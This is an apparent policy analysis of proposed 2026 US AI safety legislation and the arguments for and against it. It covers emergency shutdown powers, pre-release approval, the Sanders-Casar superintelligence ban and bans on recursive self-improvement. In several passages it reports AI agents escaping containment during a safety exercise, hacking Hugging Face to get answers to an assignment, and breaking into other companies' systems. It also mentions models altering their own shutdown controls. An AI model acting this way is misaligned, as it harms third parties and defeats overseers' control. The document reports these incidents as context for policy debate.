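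These provisions allow CAISI to act but don't require it to. An administration that opposed restrictions could decline to impose them, and a later one could impose them without going back to Congress. This may suit people who want flexible rules, but those who want a guaranteed limit on automated research would need mandatory language. Companies might also reasonably object that they can't plan around a limit that depends on which administration is in office.

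#### The 18-month wait

The Secretary's power to order an emergency halt would take effect almost immediately, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the bill's biggest problem. Even if Congress had enacted the draft on the day of its release, most duties would not have started until June 2028.

Some delay is hard to avoid because the government would first have to hire evaluators and write standards. But the wait would weaken the emergency power. The Secretary would have the power to stop a model from the start, but would not yet have evaluators inside the companies to show which model needed stopping. The Secretary would have to depend on voluntary testing, press reports and whatever the companies chose to disclose. Congress could shorten the gap by starting incident reports and evaluator access early and leaving the harder standards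 for later.

#### The sponsors' case

In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs said companies were writing their own rules while their models broke out of test environments and hacked other companies. Maloy framed the argument in a way that might appeal to more Republicans, saying companies building the most powerful systems should be able to show they have "done their homework" before wide use. The outline also promises due process and civil penalties, and would leave states free to adopt stronger protections.

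The sponsors were still asking experts and congressional committees for advice in November, so the provisions could change a good deal before introduction.

### Stopping a model in an emergency

A government may want to stop a model that turns out to be dangerous, even if it doesn't test models in advance. Lieu and Moran's House bill would give the Department of Homeland Security the power to do so. Baeza Garcia (2026) reported on July 23, in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, that the bill would let the government restrict risky models as well as shut them down. By September, Kennedy had a Senate bill ready that was also nicknamed the "kill switch" bill.

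One advantage of a kill switch is that companies don't have to wait for permission. According to Hashim and colleagues, Moran has since argued that Republicans should answer voters' worries about AI with safeguards that still let America move fast. A power reserved for emergencies fits that aim well, since most releases would go ahead as before.

An emergency order to a company works only while the company controls the model. It would not affect a copy already running on someone else's machines. If a developer had published the parameters for anyone to download, officials would have no practical way to recall every copy. Officials would also have to learn of the danger early enough to act, which is a reason to combine emergency orders with testing or incident reports, as the SAFE draft and the FRONTIER Act both do.

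Legislators would have to decide how serious a danger must be before officials can act. Jacobs said the SAFE bill's emergency authority is reserved for models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". A draft bill that Anthropic circulated to lawmakers, and that Politico published in October, sets the threshold at 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*. The Commerce Department would in effect be the only agency able to stop a model.

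Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft would arguably make it harder to prevent a dangerous release than it is today. The draft's trigger can't be the only reason, because the FRONTIER Act defines catastrophic risk with nearly the same figures. It matters more whether a new power adds to existing ones or replaces them. The government has already used export controls and informal requests to hold models back. If a statute made one department's narrow power the only lawful way to do this, the government could have less control than it does now.

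### Delay, false alarms and scarce expertise

The case for requiring approval before release is strongest where a mistake would be hard to undo. Published parameters can't be retrieved by emergency order, and fining a company after an attack with a biological weapon wouldn't reverse the harm. A company also gains most of the revenue from releasing early while the public bears much of the risk, so an official responsible for public safety has different incentives when deciding whether to allow a release.

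Critics reply that approval would delay useful products. Until a model is approved, doctors and programmers can't use it, and defenders can't use it to find security flaws before attackers do. The harm depends on how long approval takes. Evaluators inside a company could run their tests alongside the company's own, which might add little time, while a regulator that starts only after the company has finished would add more. The GPT-5.6 episode suggests that rejecting a law wouldn't eliminate delay, because OpenAI waited on the government before launching the model even without such a law.

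False alarms are a more technical worry. Suppose that 1 in 100 new models is truly dangerous, and that a test catches 90 percent of dangerous models but also wrongly flags 10 percent of safe ones. For every 1,000 models, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Cleared |
|---|---|---|
| 10 dangerous models | 9 | 1 |
| 990 safe models | 99 | 891 |

Only 9 of the 108 flagged models, or 1 in 12, would be dangerous. A regulator that refused every flagged model would mostly refuse safe ones, and companies would have good reason to complain.

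Holding back a flagged model could still make sense. If the model has a 1 in 12 chance of being dangerous, a delay costing $1 billion is worthwhile if it would prevent more than $12 billion in expected losses when the model is dangerous. Many of the catastrophes that the bills address would cost far more. On these numbers, a short hold and a second, different test would be better than an outright refusal. If the second test had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent, about 8 dangerous models and 10 safe ones would remain flagged, so nearly half of the alarms would be real. In practice, the two tests might make some of the same errors, so the second would help less.

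The objection that the government lacks enough expertise is harder to answer. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* defends private verifiers by arguing that nobody yet knows how much testing is enough to call a model safe. If so, a federal agency would be issuing permits on weak evidence. But private testers face the same problem, and licensing them doesn't by itself improve the science. The stronger argument for private firms is the claim by the FRONTIER Act's sponsors that they are agile.

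The Institute for Security and Technology pointed out that there are only about five frontier laboratories, few enough that government testing could be faster and more independent than building an industry of private assessors from nothing.

The number of staff needed for government testing depends heavily on what counts as a new model. As a rough estimate, if five developers each release six models a year, and a team of ten people needs two weeks to test each one, the government needs 60 team-weeks a year, or slightly more than one full-time team. Adding tests before internal use might double that. But if every significant internal version counts, and each developer produces 100 a year, testing would take 1,000 team-weeks, or about 20 teams and 200 people. The government would have to compete for these people with the developers, who often pay much more.

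The institute also warned more broadly that such a requirement is only as effective as CAISI's capacity allows. An approval law would therefore need a rule for what happens when the agency doesn't finish a review in time. If a model can't go ahead until the agency decides, a staff shortage would cause a pause that Congress never voted for. If a missed deadline counts as approval, the same shortage would let models through without a proper review, and a company could make that more likely by submitting several at once.

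## Bills to pause development or ban superintelligence

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, want Congress to halt the most advanced AI development until a regulator has written rules, and they want nobody ever to build superintelligence. They argue that auditors and evaluators can't make a technology safe while its own developers admit that they are losing control of it. An approval law could also halt development, though unintentionally, if the agency responsible for approvals had too few testers.

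### From an open letter to a construction ban

The call for a pause became widely known in March 2023, when more than 1,000 business leaders, scientists and AI researchers signed an open letter called "Pause Giant AI Experiments". They asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't agree quickly, but the laboratories didn't pause and no government imposed a moratorium.

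In 2025 the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and other technology leaders signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and the public strongly supported doing so. Companies could have kept improving ordinary chatbots under this ban, whereas the 2023 letter would have held chatbots at the level of GPT-4.

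Sanders quoted both documents in the findings of the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), S. 4214, which he introduced on March 25. He announced it with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat. The bill was meant to slow AI down and "give democracy a chance to catch up", according to his office's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

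The bill would do this by freezing the construction and upgrading of AI data centers, the large computer facilities that train and run the models, from the day it became law. The freeze would cover any site where a company develops or runs AI at scale. It would also cover any site above 20 megawatts that has liquid cooling or can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack.

Companies could keep training models in the data centers they already have. The bill doesn't define upgrading, but the word presumably covers replacing old chips with faster ones, so the country's computing power would roughly level off. Better algorithms would still improve the models. If these halved the compute needed for a given ability every year, after three years the same data centers could train models as though they had eight times the computing power.

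Safety is only one of the bill's concerns. The moratorium on construction would end only after Congress had passed laws that met the bill's conditions, including one that expressly terminated it. Those laws would have to require government approval of AI products before release. They would also have to prevent job losses from AI, share the industry's wealth with the public, protect electricity bills and the climate, let communities reject projects, and require union jobs.

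The moratorium's list of conditions gives the industry a reason to bargain, since it would need a large package of legislation before it could build again. But one Congress can't bind the next, so a later majority could repeal the moratorium with a one-sentence bill, even if none of the conditions had been met.

The bill would also bar exports of AI computing hardware to any country without comparable laws. Since the United States has not passed such laws, the ban would probably apply to every other country at first.

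### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

On September 3, Sanders and Casar announced a more direct measure. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence. The sponsors had not yet released a full text, so the first reactions were to a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. They unveiled the bill itself on September 23, and the Senate version is S. 5493. It differs from the summary in several ways:

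| | Summary of September 3 | Bill as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence, first definition | AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks | AI that exceeds human performance in most domains or tasks |
| Superintelligence, second definition | AI able to disempower humanity, including by undermining the US government | AI able to destroy or disempower humanity |
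| What the pause covers | "Advanced AI", with no threshold | Systems trained with at least 10^25 operations |
| What ends the pause | A regulator that is running and has clear rules and review processes | A department that is fully staffed and has clear rules |
| Dangerous abilities | The regulator supervises their removal | Nobody may build or hold a system with any of six "precursor" traits |

Most of the right-hand column comes from Stan (2026), *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, which takes the compute threshold from a longer summary the sponsors published with the bill. Under the early September version of the first definition, a system that only equaled people at a broad range of tasks would have counted as superintelligence, but it doesn't under the bill.

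#### The pause and the ban

The pause would start immediately. Its threshold of 10^25 operations is a tenth of the one in the FRONTIER Act. A cluster of 100,000 chips that needs a month for a run of 10^26 operations would finish a run of 10^25 in about three days, so the pause would cover many models well behind the frontier. Development of smaller systems could continue. Casar stressed that the bill would not pause all AI and said he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

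The ban, by contrast, is permanent, and it covers more than superintelligence itself. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes the text, under which no one may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one precursor trait, defined as a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. The first trait listed is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Others are bypassing restrictions to hack into computers, helping to design weapons of mass destruction, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions.

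The precursor ban applies to internal use as well as release, so it avoids the gap that Kwon and Casper found in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill. But Reason, a libertarian magazine that opposes the bill, argues that it would outlaw today's leading models. The sponsors themselves said in their press release that current models can hack into computers and automate AI research. The reach of the definitions is open to dispute, but if the magazine is right, a company would have to remove those abilities from its models before it could resume work after the pause.

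#### The new department

A cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence would enforce these provisions, with advice from a board of experts. According to the September 3 summary, the department's three main tasks would be monitoring frontier systems at every stage, supervising the removal of dangerous capabilities, and supervising the destruction of any superintelligence that someone built anyway. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison.

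After the pause, any company that builds or sells advanced AI would need a charter from the department. It would have to submit a plan before starting to develop a system and get final approval before releasing it to the public. Of these two checks, Schiff's MONITOR Act includes only the approval before release. Requiring a plan at the start would let officials object before a company had spent billions of dollars on training, but they would have to judge a model that doesn't exist yet.

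#### The international aim

The department would work with the State Department toward international agreements to ban superintelligence. The September 3 summary also mentions export controls and coordination with allies. The bill came out during a state visit by Chinese President Xi Jinping, and Sanders urged Trump to work with Xi on a ban. That same week, Trump told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

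The domestic pause would not depend on any international agreement. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, object to a mandatory pause without such an agreement.

#### Support and doubts

Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games" (*‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''*, Associated Press report in Fortune, 2026).

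Other people who take the danger seriously think the bill goes too far. On September 3, the AI critic Gary Marcus wrote in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Marcus, 2026) that he could accept a temporary pause, even one lasting years, and strongly supported a new agency, but opposed a permanent ban by one country alone. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors on the day of the unveiling but called for "a more measured approach".

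### A narrower ban on self-improving AI

The bill had little chance in a Republican Congress, and in November Casar began to promote a smaller one in response to a report from METR, the nonprofit evaluator, on research inside Anthropic. METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the acceleration came from using AI in the research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the range of this rough estimate as 1.3 to 3 times.

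GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* reports that in August 2026, AI systems completed 26 percent of Anthropic's internal research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from 1 percent five months earlier. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its study, argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. That extrapolation could be wrong, because research could run into bottlenecks that don't show in the data so far.

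A day after METR's report, Casar posted "Ban RSI" on X, short for recursive self-improvement. In a podcast interview released on November 11, he said that a "skinny bill" on this one subject would be an important priority for the next Congress and might win Republican votes. When asked how such a ban would work, he pointed to the bill he had written with Sanders.

The Sanders-Casar bill uses the phrase "recursive self-improvement" only once and doesn't define it. Its precursor trait about automating research is much broader, and a model that only made human researchers much faster could be illegal under it. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses the phrase for full automation, in which AI research needs no human intervention. Under that definition, a company could stay within the law by keeping a few people in the process. Casar would have to choose a line somewhere between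 the bill's wording and AISI's definition.

CNBC reported in September that Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, was planning a bill with a similar ban. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) describes the bill, the Human Control Over AI Act, which would prohibit recursive self-improvement. It would also prohibit models that, on their own, alter their main goals or the controls for containing them and shutting them down. The prohibition would last until federal guardrails existed and a new agency approved the activity. The draft SAFE AI Act would also let CAISI forbid fully automated research but wouldn't require it to, whereas Khanna and Casar would make prohibition the default.

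A ban on AI self-improvement would affect fewer companies than a general pause and leave most products alone. It would also do less to prevent danger, because developers could still train larger models with human researchers in charge, and those models might also become dangerous, though later.

### The case for stopping

#### Safety work is falling behind

Sanders bases his argument on AI companies' own disclosures. During a safety exercise, more than 1,000 OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face, an AI company, to find answers to an assignment. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Sanders argues that if the leaders of these companies admit they are losing control, it is irresponsible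 to let them make the technology more advanced.

The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act considered an escape of this kind and concluded that companies should report such incidents. Whether better monitoring is enough depends largely on how quickly new models arrive. Suppose that finding and fixing the dangers in a new model takes nine months. If a new generation arrives every year, safety researchers finish with three months to spare. If the pace doubles to one every six months, the next model appears while they are still working on the last.

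AISI's *Technical primer*, published on November 30, similarly warns that faster research could outpace the work of measuring capabilities, assessing risks and testing safeguards. It also gives reasons why progress might slow down instead. AI could speed up safety research as well, which would shorten the nine months too. The argument for a pause is strongest if safety work is harder to automate than other AI research, perhaps because people have to check the results themselves before they can trust them.

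#### No company can stop alone

Anthropic said in 2023 that it would pause scaling or delay new models if the technology outpaced its safeguards, and OpenAI and Meta made comparable statements in 2025. Sanders and Casar say none of the three has taken meaningful steps to back up these statements.

Competition gives a company a reason to keep going even if its managers are worried. Suppose that each of five developers has a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them does so is:

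1 − 0.98^5 ≈ 9.6 percent

The risk from this source disappears if all five developers stop, but it falls only to 7.8 percent if one does, and that company gives up its place in the market. Each developer might therefore want all five to stop but still refuse to go first.

In early 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies were also pausing. Amodei said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did too. A federal law could bind their American rivals but not developers abroad, so it would not fully meet either man's condition.

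#### The harm may be permanent

Hinton has put the chance that AI will "wipe us out" at 10 to 20 percent, a figure that Sanders included in the findings of his data center bill. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who endorsed the superintelligence ban in a personal capacity, thinks catastrophe is the most likely outcome on the current path. These are personal judgments, and no one can reliably calculate the odds. But supporters don't need a precise estimate, because Congress can lift a pause that turns out to be unnecessary and the benefits of AI will arrive late, while there may be no chance to correct the mistake if superintelligence escapes human control.

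Delay can also do permanent harm, for instance to patients who die before a treatment arrives, so the risk of irreversible harm from AI isn't enough by itself to justify a pause. Supporters also have to believe that the danger is more than remote and that a pause would reduce it. Even people who accept that the danger is more than remote often dispute that a pause would help.

#### The public has not agreed to it

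Sanders said when he announced the bill that "the American people and people throughout the world must determine that future." The signers of the 2023 letter had likewise objected to leaving such decisions to "unelected tech leaders". Casar said that cutting-edge AI is less regulated than the average food truck.

This argument would hold even if superintelligence were safe, because a machine that outperformed people at most tasks would change how nearly everyone works and lives, and a few companies would have made that choice for them. An act of Congress would be a form of public consent to the pause, but under the Sanders-Casar bill, officials in the new department could end it without another vote. The 2025 statement called for strong public support before its proposed prohibition was lifted.

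### When would a pause end?

The proposals have little in common on this point:

| Proposal | What would stop | What would let it resume |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 open letter | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | The passage of at least six months |
| 2025 statement | Developing superintelligence | Broad scientific consensus on safety, and strong public support |
| Data Center Moratorium Act | Building and upgrading AI data centers | New laws that meet the bill's conditions and end the moratorium |
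| Sanders-Casar pause | Advanced AI development | A fully staffed department with clear rules |
| Sanders-Casar ban | Superintelligence and systems with precursor traits | Nothing short of a new law |
| Khanna's planned bill | Self-improving models | Federal guardrails, and an agency's approval |
| Casar's "skinny bill" | Recursive self-improvement | "Better control on the situation", in his words |

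An advantage of the condition in the Sanders-Casar pause is that officials could meet it without solving a scientific problem. But it depends on how quickly the government can set up a new cabinet department, which needs money from Congress and a secretary whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Congress created in July 2010, had no Senate-confirmed director until July 2013. The SAFE AI Act would allow 18 months before most of its rules take effect, and it would use an existing department.

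"Fully staffed" is an especially demanding condition. Large agencies nearly always have vacancies, so under a strict reading it might never be met. A president who liked the pause could prolong it by leaving posts empty, and a Congress that refused to fund the department would prolong it unintentionally.

A president who disliked the pause could end it quickly by filling the posts with people who shared that view and having them publish a few lenient rules. A rule requiring companies to notify the department before a training run, for example, would be clear but would not make any model safer. The condition does not require evidence that developers can control the systems they are about to build, so the pause could end without any progress on safety.

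The sponsors' bill answers the second worry with permanent controls, which the government would set up during the pause and enforce afterward. Companies would still need charters and approvals, and superintelligence would remain illegal. Researchers therefore wouldn't have to solve the safety problem before the pause ends, as long as the department could recognize a dangerous project and refuse it. A lenient department wouldn't do that, however, so this answer is weakest if the pause ends too soon.

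The precursor ban would give some protection even then, because it is part of the statute and the department couldn't repeal it. But if the ban already covers today's leading models, as Reason contends, the companies would be unable to resume most frontier work even if the pause ended on schedule.

The sponsors have a weaker response to the concern that a pause could drag on. Casar says most AI could continue, which would make a long pause less disruptive, and some supporters would welcome one. Marcus, for example, would let a pause run until there were much better ideas about both regulation and alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. That condition ties the end of the pause more closely to safety, but someone would have to decide when the ideas were good enough. The 2025 statement has the same difficulty, because a small group of dissenting scientists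 could dispute a consensus indefinitely.

Congress could reduce both risks by making the pause expire on a set date unless lawmakers vote to renew it, and by requiring the department to publish evidence beforehand on specific questions, such as whether outside testers can reliably detect a model that deceives them. Lawmakers would then be responsible for the decision to resume. But they might also let the pause lapse because they couldn't agree, and most AI bills so far have failed for that reason.

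## The case against new federal controls

Many opponents of new federal controls think a bad law would do more harm than no law, but they disagree about which laws would be bad. President Trump wrote on September 14, 2026, that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", Roll Call reported. Senator Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, disputed Trump's claim that the danger was a hoax, but he wanted the industry to work out its own rules first, in "a kind of Manhattan Project". He thought Congress could then write some of those rules into law.

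Speaker Johnson has been less consistent. On September 13 he told NBC that the country had to "put up some guardrails" and that he would call the House back for a vote "if we had a solution" (Phifer, *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*, 2026). On CNN the same day, he urged Congress to resist an emergency moratorium. On September 29, hours before the companies signed their accord at the White House, he said of guardrails, "I hope it's voluntary" (Stan, *'I hope it's voluntary'*, 2026).

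Other opponents include David Sacks, who was Trump's AI czar until March and now chairs the president's council of science advisers. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, attacked the Sanders-Casar bill in a statement by its president, Daniel Castro (ITIF, 2026). The Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued against licensing in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). Even Amodei, who wants to slow frontier AI development, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" (quoted in Lifland, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, 2026).

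| Opponent | Would accept | Rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Trump | Existing criminal and regulatory powers | New restrictions on AI companies |
| Sacks | Product liability; companies slowing themselves down | An approval process; an antitrust waiver |
| Johnson | Voluntary commitments, and perhaps a law with broad support | A moratorium |
| Tillis | Industry rules that Congress partly enacts | Rules that start with the government |
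| ITIF | More federal work on safety research, testing and security | A ban on more capable AI |
| Kapoor and Narayanan | Transparency, audits and legal protection for safety researchers | Licensing |
| Amodei | A slower pace of development | A pause |

An argument that defeats a pause may therefore leave a reporting duty untouched.

### Speculative risks

Trump called fears of AI "destroying Humanity" a hoax and compared them to the Russia investigation and his two impeachments (Stan, 2026, *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*). Sacks spoke of a "panic" in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. Writing for ITIF, Castro argued more carefully that AI's benefits are already tangible "while many of the most dire risks remain speculative", so safety research should proceed alongside development.

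Kapoor and Narayanan have developed this position furthest. They accept that AI will help some attackers, but they doubt that withholding models is a good defense. To the extent that nuclear controls work, they work because a bomb needs enriched uranium, and AI has no equivalent bottleneck. Rival states can match a frontier model within months, and open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, are also only months behind. A licensing system would therefore gain a few months at most, unless the government kept tightening it.

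Opponents of new controls would put the effort into resilience, the capacity to withstand an attack and recover from it. For years, free software tools have found security flaws on a scale no human could match, and although attackers could use them too, defenders made them a standard part of their work. Even with a chatbot's help, someone planning a biological attack still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Governments can therefore screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials, defenses that work whether or not the attacker used AI.

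Reformers reply that resilience takes time the country may not have. It requires work by thousands of hospitals, schools and utilities, and Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the federal government isn't known for coordinating such efforts well. A few months' warning could help a hospital that is still patching its computers. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* also disputes the pair's view that strict "speed limits" constrain AI progress and that people can control advanced AI without first giving it the right goals. METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic is some evidence against a strict speed limit.

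Better data on incidents would help show whether the skeptics are right. Their case would be stronger if more capable models caused no worse accidents and defenders kept fixing flaws before attackers could use them, and weaker if models kept escaping despite better safeguards. Skeptics therefore have their own reason to want incident reports. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an earlier essay by Kapoor and Narayanan published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, makes reducing uncertainty a leading goal of policy.

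### Laws that already exist

"We already have tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies!" Trump wrote in a post quoted by Roll Call. He didn't list the powers, but there are many. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to break into a computer, whatever tool the intruder uses, and other statutes outlaw biological weapons. The Food and Drug Administration reviews medical devices that contain AI, and people injured by a defective product can sue its maker.

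Sacks relies mainly on the last of these. He told Anthropic and OpenAI to stop demanding an approval process that would supersede product liability, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). A company with a federal permit could tell a jury that the government had judged its model safe. Without one, it would have to defend its own decisions, which gives it a reason to be careful even about dangers regulators haven't thought of.

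However, most of these laws apply only after someone has been hurt, and the criminal ones usually require intent. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes people who knowingly or intentionally enter a computer without permission. When AI models broke into outside companies' systems during tests in 2026, their developers apparently hadn't meant them to, so a prosecutor would probably have had no case. A civil suit doesn't require intent, but American courts disagree about whether software counts as a product. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that a House Democrat floated a draft bill in October to make it easier to sue AI developers. People who would rather rely on liability than on a regulator have good reason to support such a bill.

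Europe will soon provide some evidence. Constantin notes that from December 9, 2026, the European Union will apply strict product liability to standalone software, so victims won't have to prove carelessness. If victims win compensation and insurers start demanding safety tests before they cover a developer, Sacks's case will look much stronger. But the EU also has its AI Act, so it will be hard to tell which law made companies more careful. Ordinary lawsuits also can't show how well liability deters catastrophes.

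### Companies can slow down by themselves

Johnson said on September 15, "They can self-police, they can self-regulate." Sacks made the same point to Anthropic and OpenAI, arguing that because they are at the frontier of AI development, the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence is for them to agree not to build it.

Johnson also doubts that Congress could write good rules. Phifer reported that he told CNN the companies "all have very different ideas" about guardrails and that Congress is "obviously less qualified" than they are. House and Senate groups published principles for AI policy in 2024, and Johnson now considers much of that work obsolete because the technology has advanced so much (Office of Speaker Mike Johnson's *Speaker Johnson Addresses Press Following Meeting with President Trump*, 2026). A company can change its safety policy in a week, while amending a statute can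 take years. Congress could limit this problem by leaving technical standards to an agency, as the FRONTIER Act does.

The best reply to Johnson comes from employees of frontier AI companies. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 of them wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development, but they didn't endorse a pause or a particular bill.

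Companies that won't slow down alone could do so together, but antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to hold back their products. Sacks dismissed this concern and accused the companies of wanting a waiver "so you can form a cartel". The Justice Department could resolve much of this dispute fairly quickly, because companies can describe a planned agreement to it and ask whether it would sue. If the department said it would not, Sacks would be right that they don't need a waiver. If it said it would, or refused to answer, the companies could slow down only individually, which the employees say competition prevents.

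It would also help to know whether any company will hold back a profitable model for long while a rival sells a similar one. Voluntary commitments have a mixed record so far, and few have been tested in that situation.

### Rules that only large companies can afford

Compliance has fixed costs. A legal and testing operation that costs $10 million a year takes 0.1 percent of revenue at a company that earns $10 billion, but 10 percent at one that earns $100 million. Large companies may therefore welcome rules that keep smaller rivals out.

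In his September 14 posts, Trump asked why the leaders of an industry would call for regulation that could drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". One possible answer is the incumbency argument, which assumes that regulation would protect those leaders from competition. But a rule that protected the biggest companies in this way would be unlikely to ruin them as well.

Open-weight developers can't switch off a model once they publish it. According to Roll Call, Lieu and Moran's bill would require powerful frontier models to have a "kill switch". An open-weight developer could build one in, but users could remove it from their own copies. Kapoor and Narayanan think any serious attempt to stop dangerous abilities from spreading would have to restrict open-weight models.

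Opponents compare these proposals to the US government's attempts to restrict encryption software. The government imposed export controls, proposed back doors that would let officials read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released an encryption program. Courts and later administrations undid most of these restrictions, and encryption later made online banking and shopping possible. They argue that officials who restrict a general-purpose technology early can't know which benefits they are giving up.

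Supporters of the FRONTIER Act have a good answer to objections about cost, because its strictest tier covers only the largest companies. That answer is weaker for the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, which would require testing of any system above its compute threshold regardless of the developer's size, and for the Sanders-Casar bill, which would require a charter even for models well behind the frontier.

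No revenue threshold solves the problem of open-weight models. Reformers can argue that publishing a model's weights deserves more caution because nobody can reverse it, but then they have to accept that some useful models will never be published.

State laws in California and New York offer a partial test of the incumbency argument. The argument will be stronger if small developers there merge with larger ones, leave the market or stop publishing their models, and say that compliance is the reason. If the rules noticeably affect only the largest companies, Congress could copy the states' thresholds with more confidence.

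### The cost of delay

Trump calls AI and data centers "the Greatest Economic Development Engine in History". ITIF argues that a ban would sacrifice medical breakthroughs, higher productivity and lower costs for families. Neither estimates the loss, but it could be large. If better AI would add half a percentage point to economic growth each year, a pause that delayed this by one year would leave a $30 trillion economy about $150 billion smaller than it would otherwise have been, and the gap would persist.

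If a pause delayed by a year treatments that would save a million lives annually worldwide, a million people would die as a result. Their deaths would be just as real as deaths from an AI accident, even though nobody could say which patients would have lived.

Reformers can use the same figure in their own calculation. The pause would save more lives than it cost, on average, if it reduced the probability of a catastrophe that killed all 8 billion people by more than:

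1 million ÷ 8 billion = 0.0125 percent

Anyone who shares Hinton's view of the danger will find that easy to believe. Lifland, who wants a pause, thinks it would take many years of slowdown to make the risk very small, but even ten years at the same annual cost would raise the figure only to 0.125 percent. Critics can fairly object that this calculation could justify almost any restriction, because it multiplies a guess by an enormous number. They can also deny that a pause would reduce the risk at all, particularly if China kept going. The cost of delay is therefore a strong argument mainly for people who already think the danger is remote or that a pause wouldn't help.

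Another of the skeptics' arguments is a reason to think a short delay would do less harm. Kapoor and Narayanan think new AI abilities affect the economy slowly, because companies first have to build products and reorganize their work. If so, hospitals and businesses could keep finding new uses for existing models for some time during a pause. Researchers could test this by comparing what organizations gain from switching to the newest model with what they gain from making better use of an older one.

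Some writers reject the choice between speed and a halt. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) thinks that stopping AI progress and resuming later from a worse position would be a blunder, and that a slower pace might work but nobody has yet explained how to achieve it. In *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, Rao (2026) sums up the case for caution in the slogan "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". For instance, a major accident could lead to much harsher restrictions than audits or tests. Audits and tests need not add much delay, so the harm from delay is mostly an argument against a pause or slow approvals.

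### A power that presidents could misuse

A government that can block an AI model can also threaten to do so, and critics can point to a recent example from federal regulation of television. In September 2025 Brendan Carr, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), objected to remarks by the ABC comedian Jimmy Kimmel. "We can do this the easy way or the hard way," Carr said, according to Fortune (2025), and ABC suspended Kimmel's show. Trump has also written that networks should lose their licenses for unfair coverage of Republicans, according to Mediaite's *Trump Rages That 'Biased' ABC, NBC Should Have Licenses 'Revoked'*.

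Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* describes conservatives pressuring AI companies over what chatbots say about politics, much as they had pressured social networks. Under a licensing law, an official could apply that pressure just by delaying a permit. If a new model would earn $500 million a month, three months of "further review" would cost its developer $1.5 billion. The company might decide it was cheaper to change how the model talks about the president. Officials could also give a friendly company its permit early.

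Kapoor and Narayanan think governments may end up controlling which AI products and research people can share. They cite the U.S. government's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, a label that can cause a company to lose government business.

Reformers reply that the president already has much of this power, with fewer checks on it. They can cite the export controls on Anthropic's models as evidence. Trahan says her bill would put responsibility for AI safety in the Commerce Department "out in the open where the public can see it". Kapoor and Narayanan's own standard partly supports this reply, because an act of Congress goes through the normal process of government, and they are most suspicious of measures that bypass it, such as emergency declarations and executive orders.

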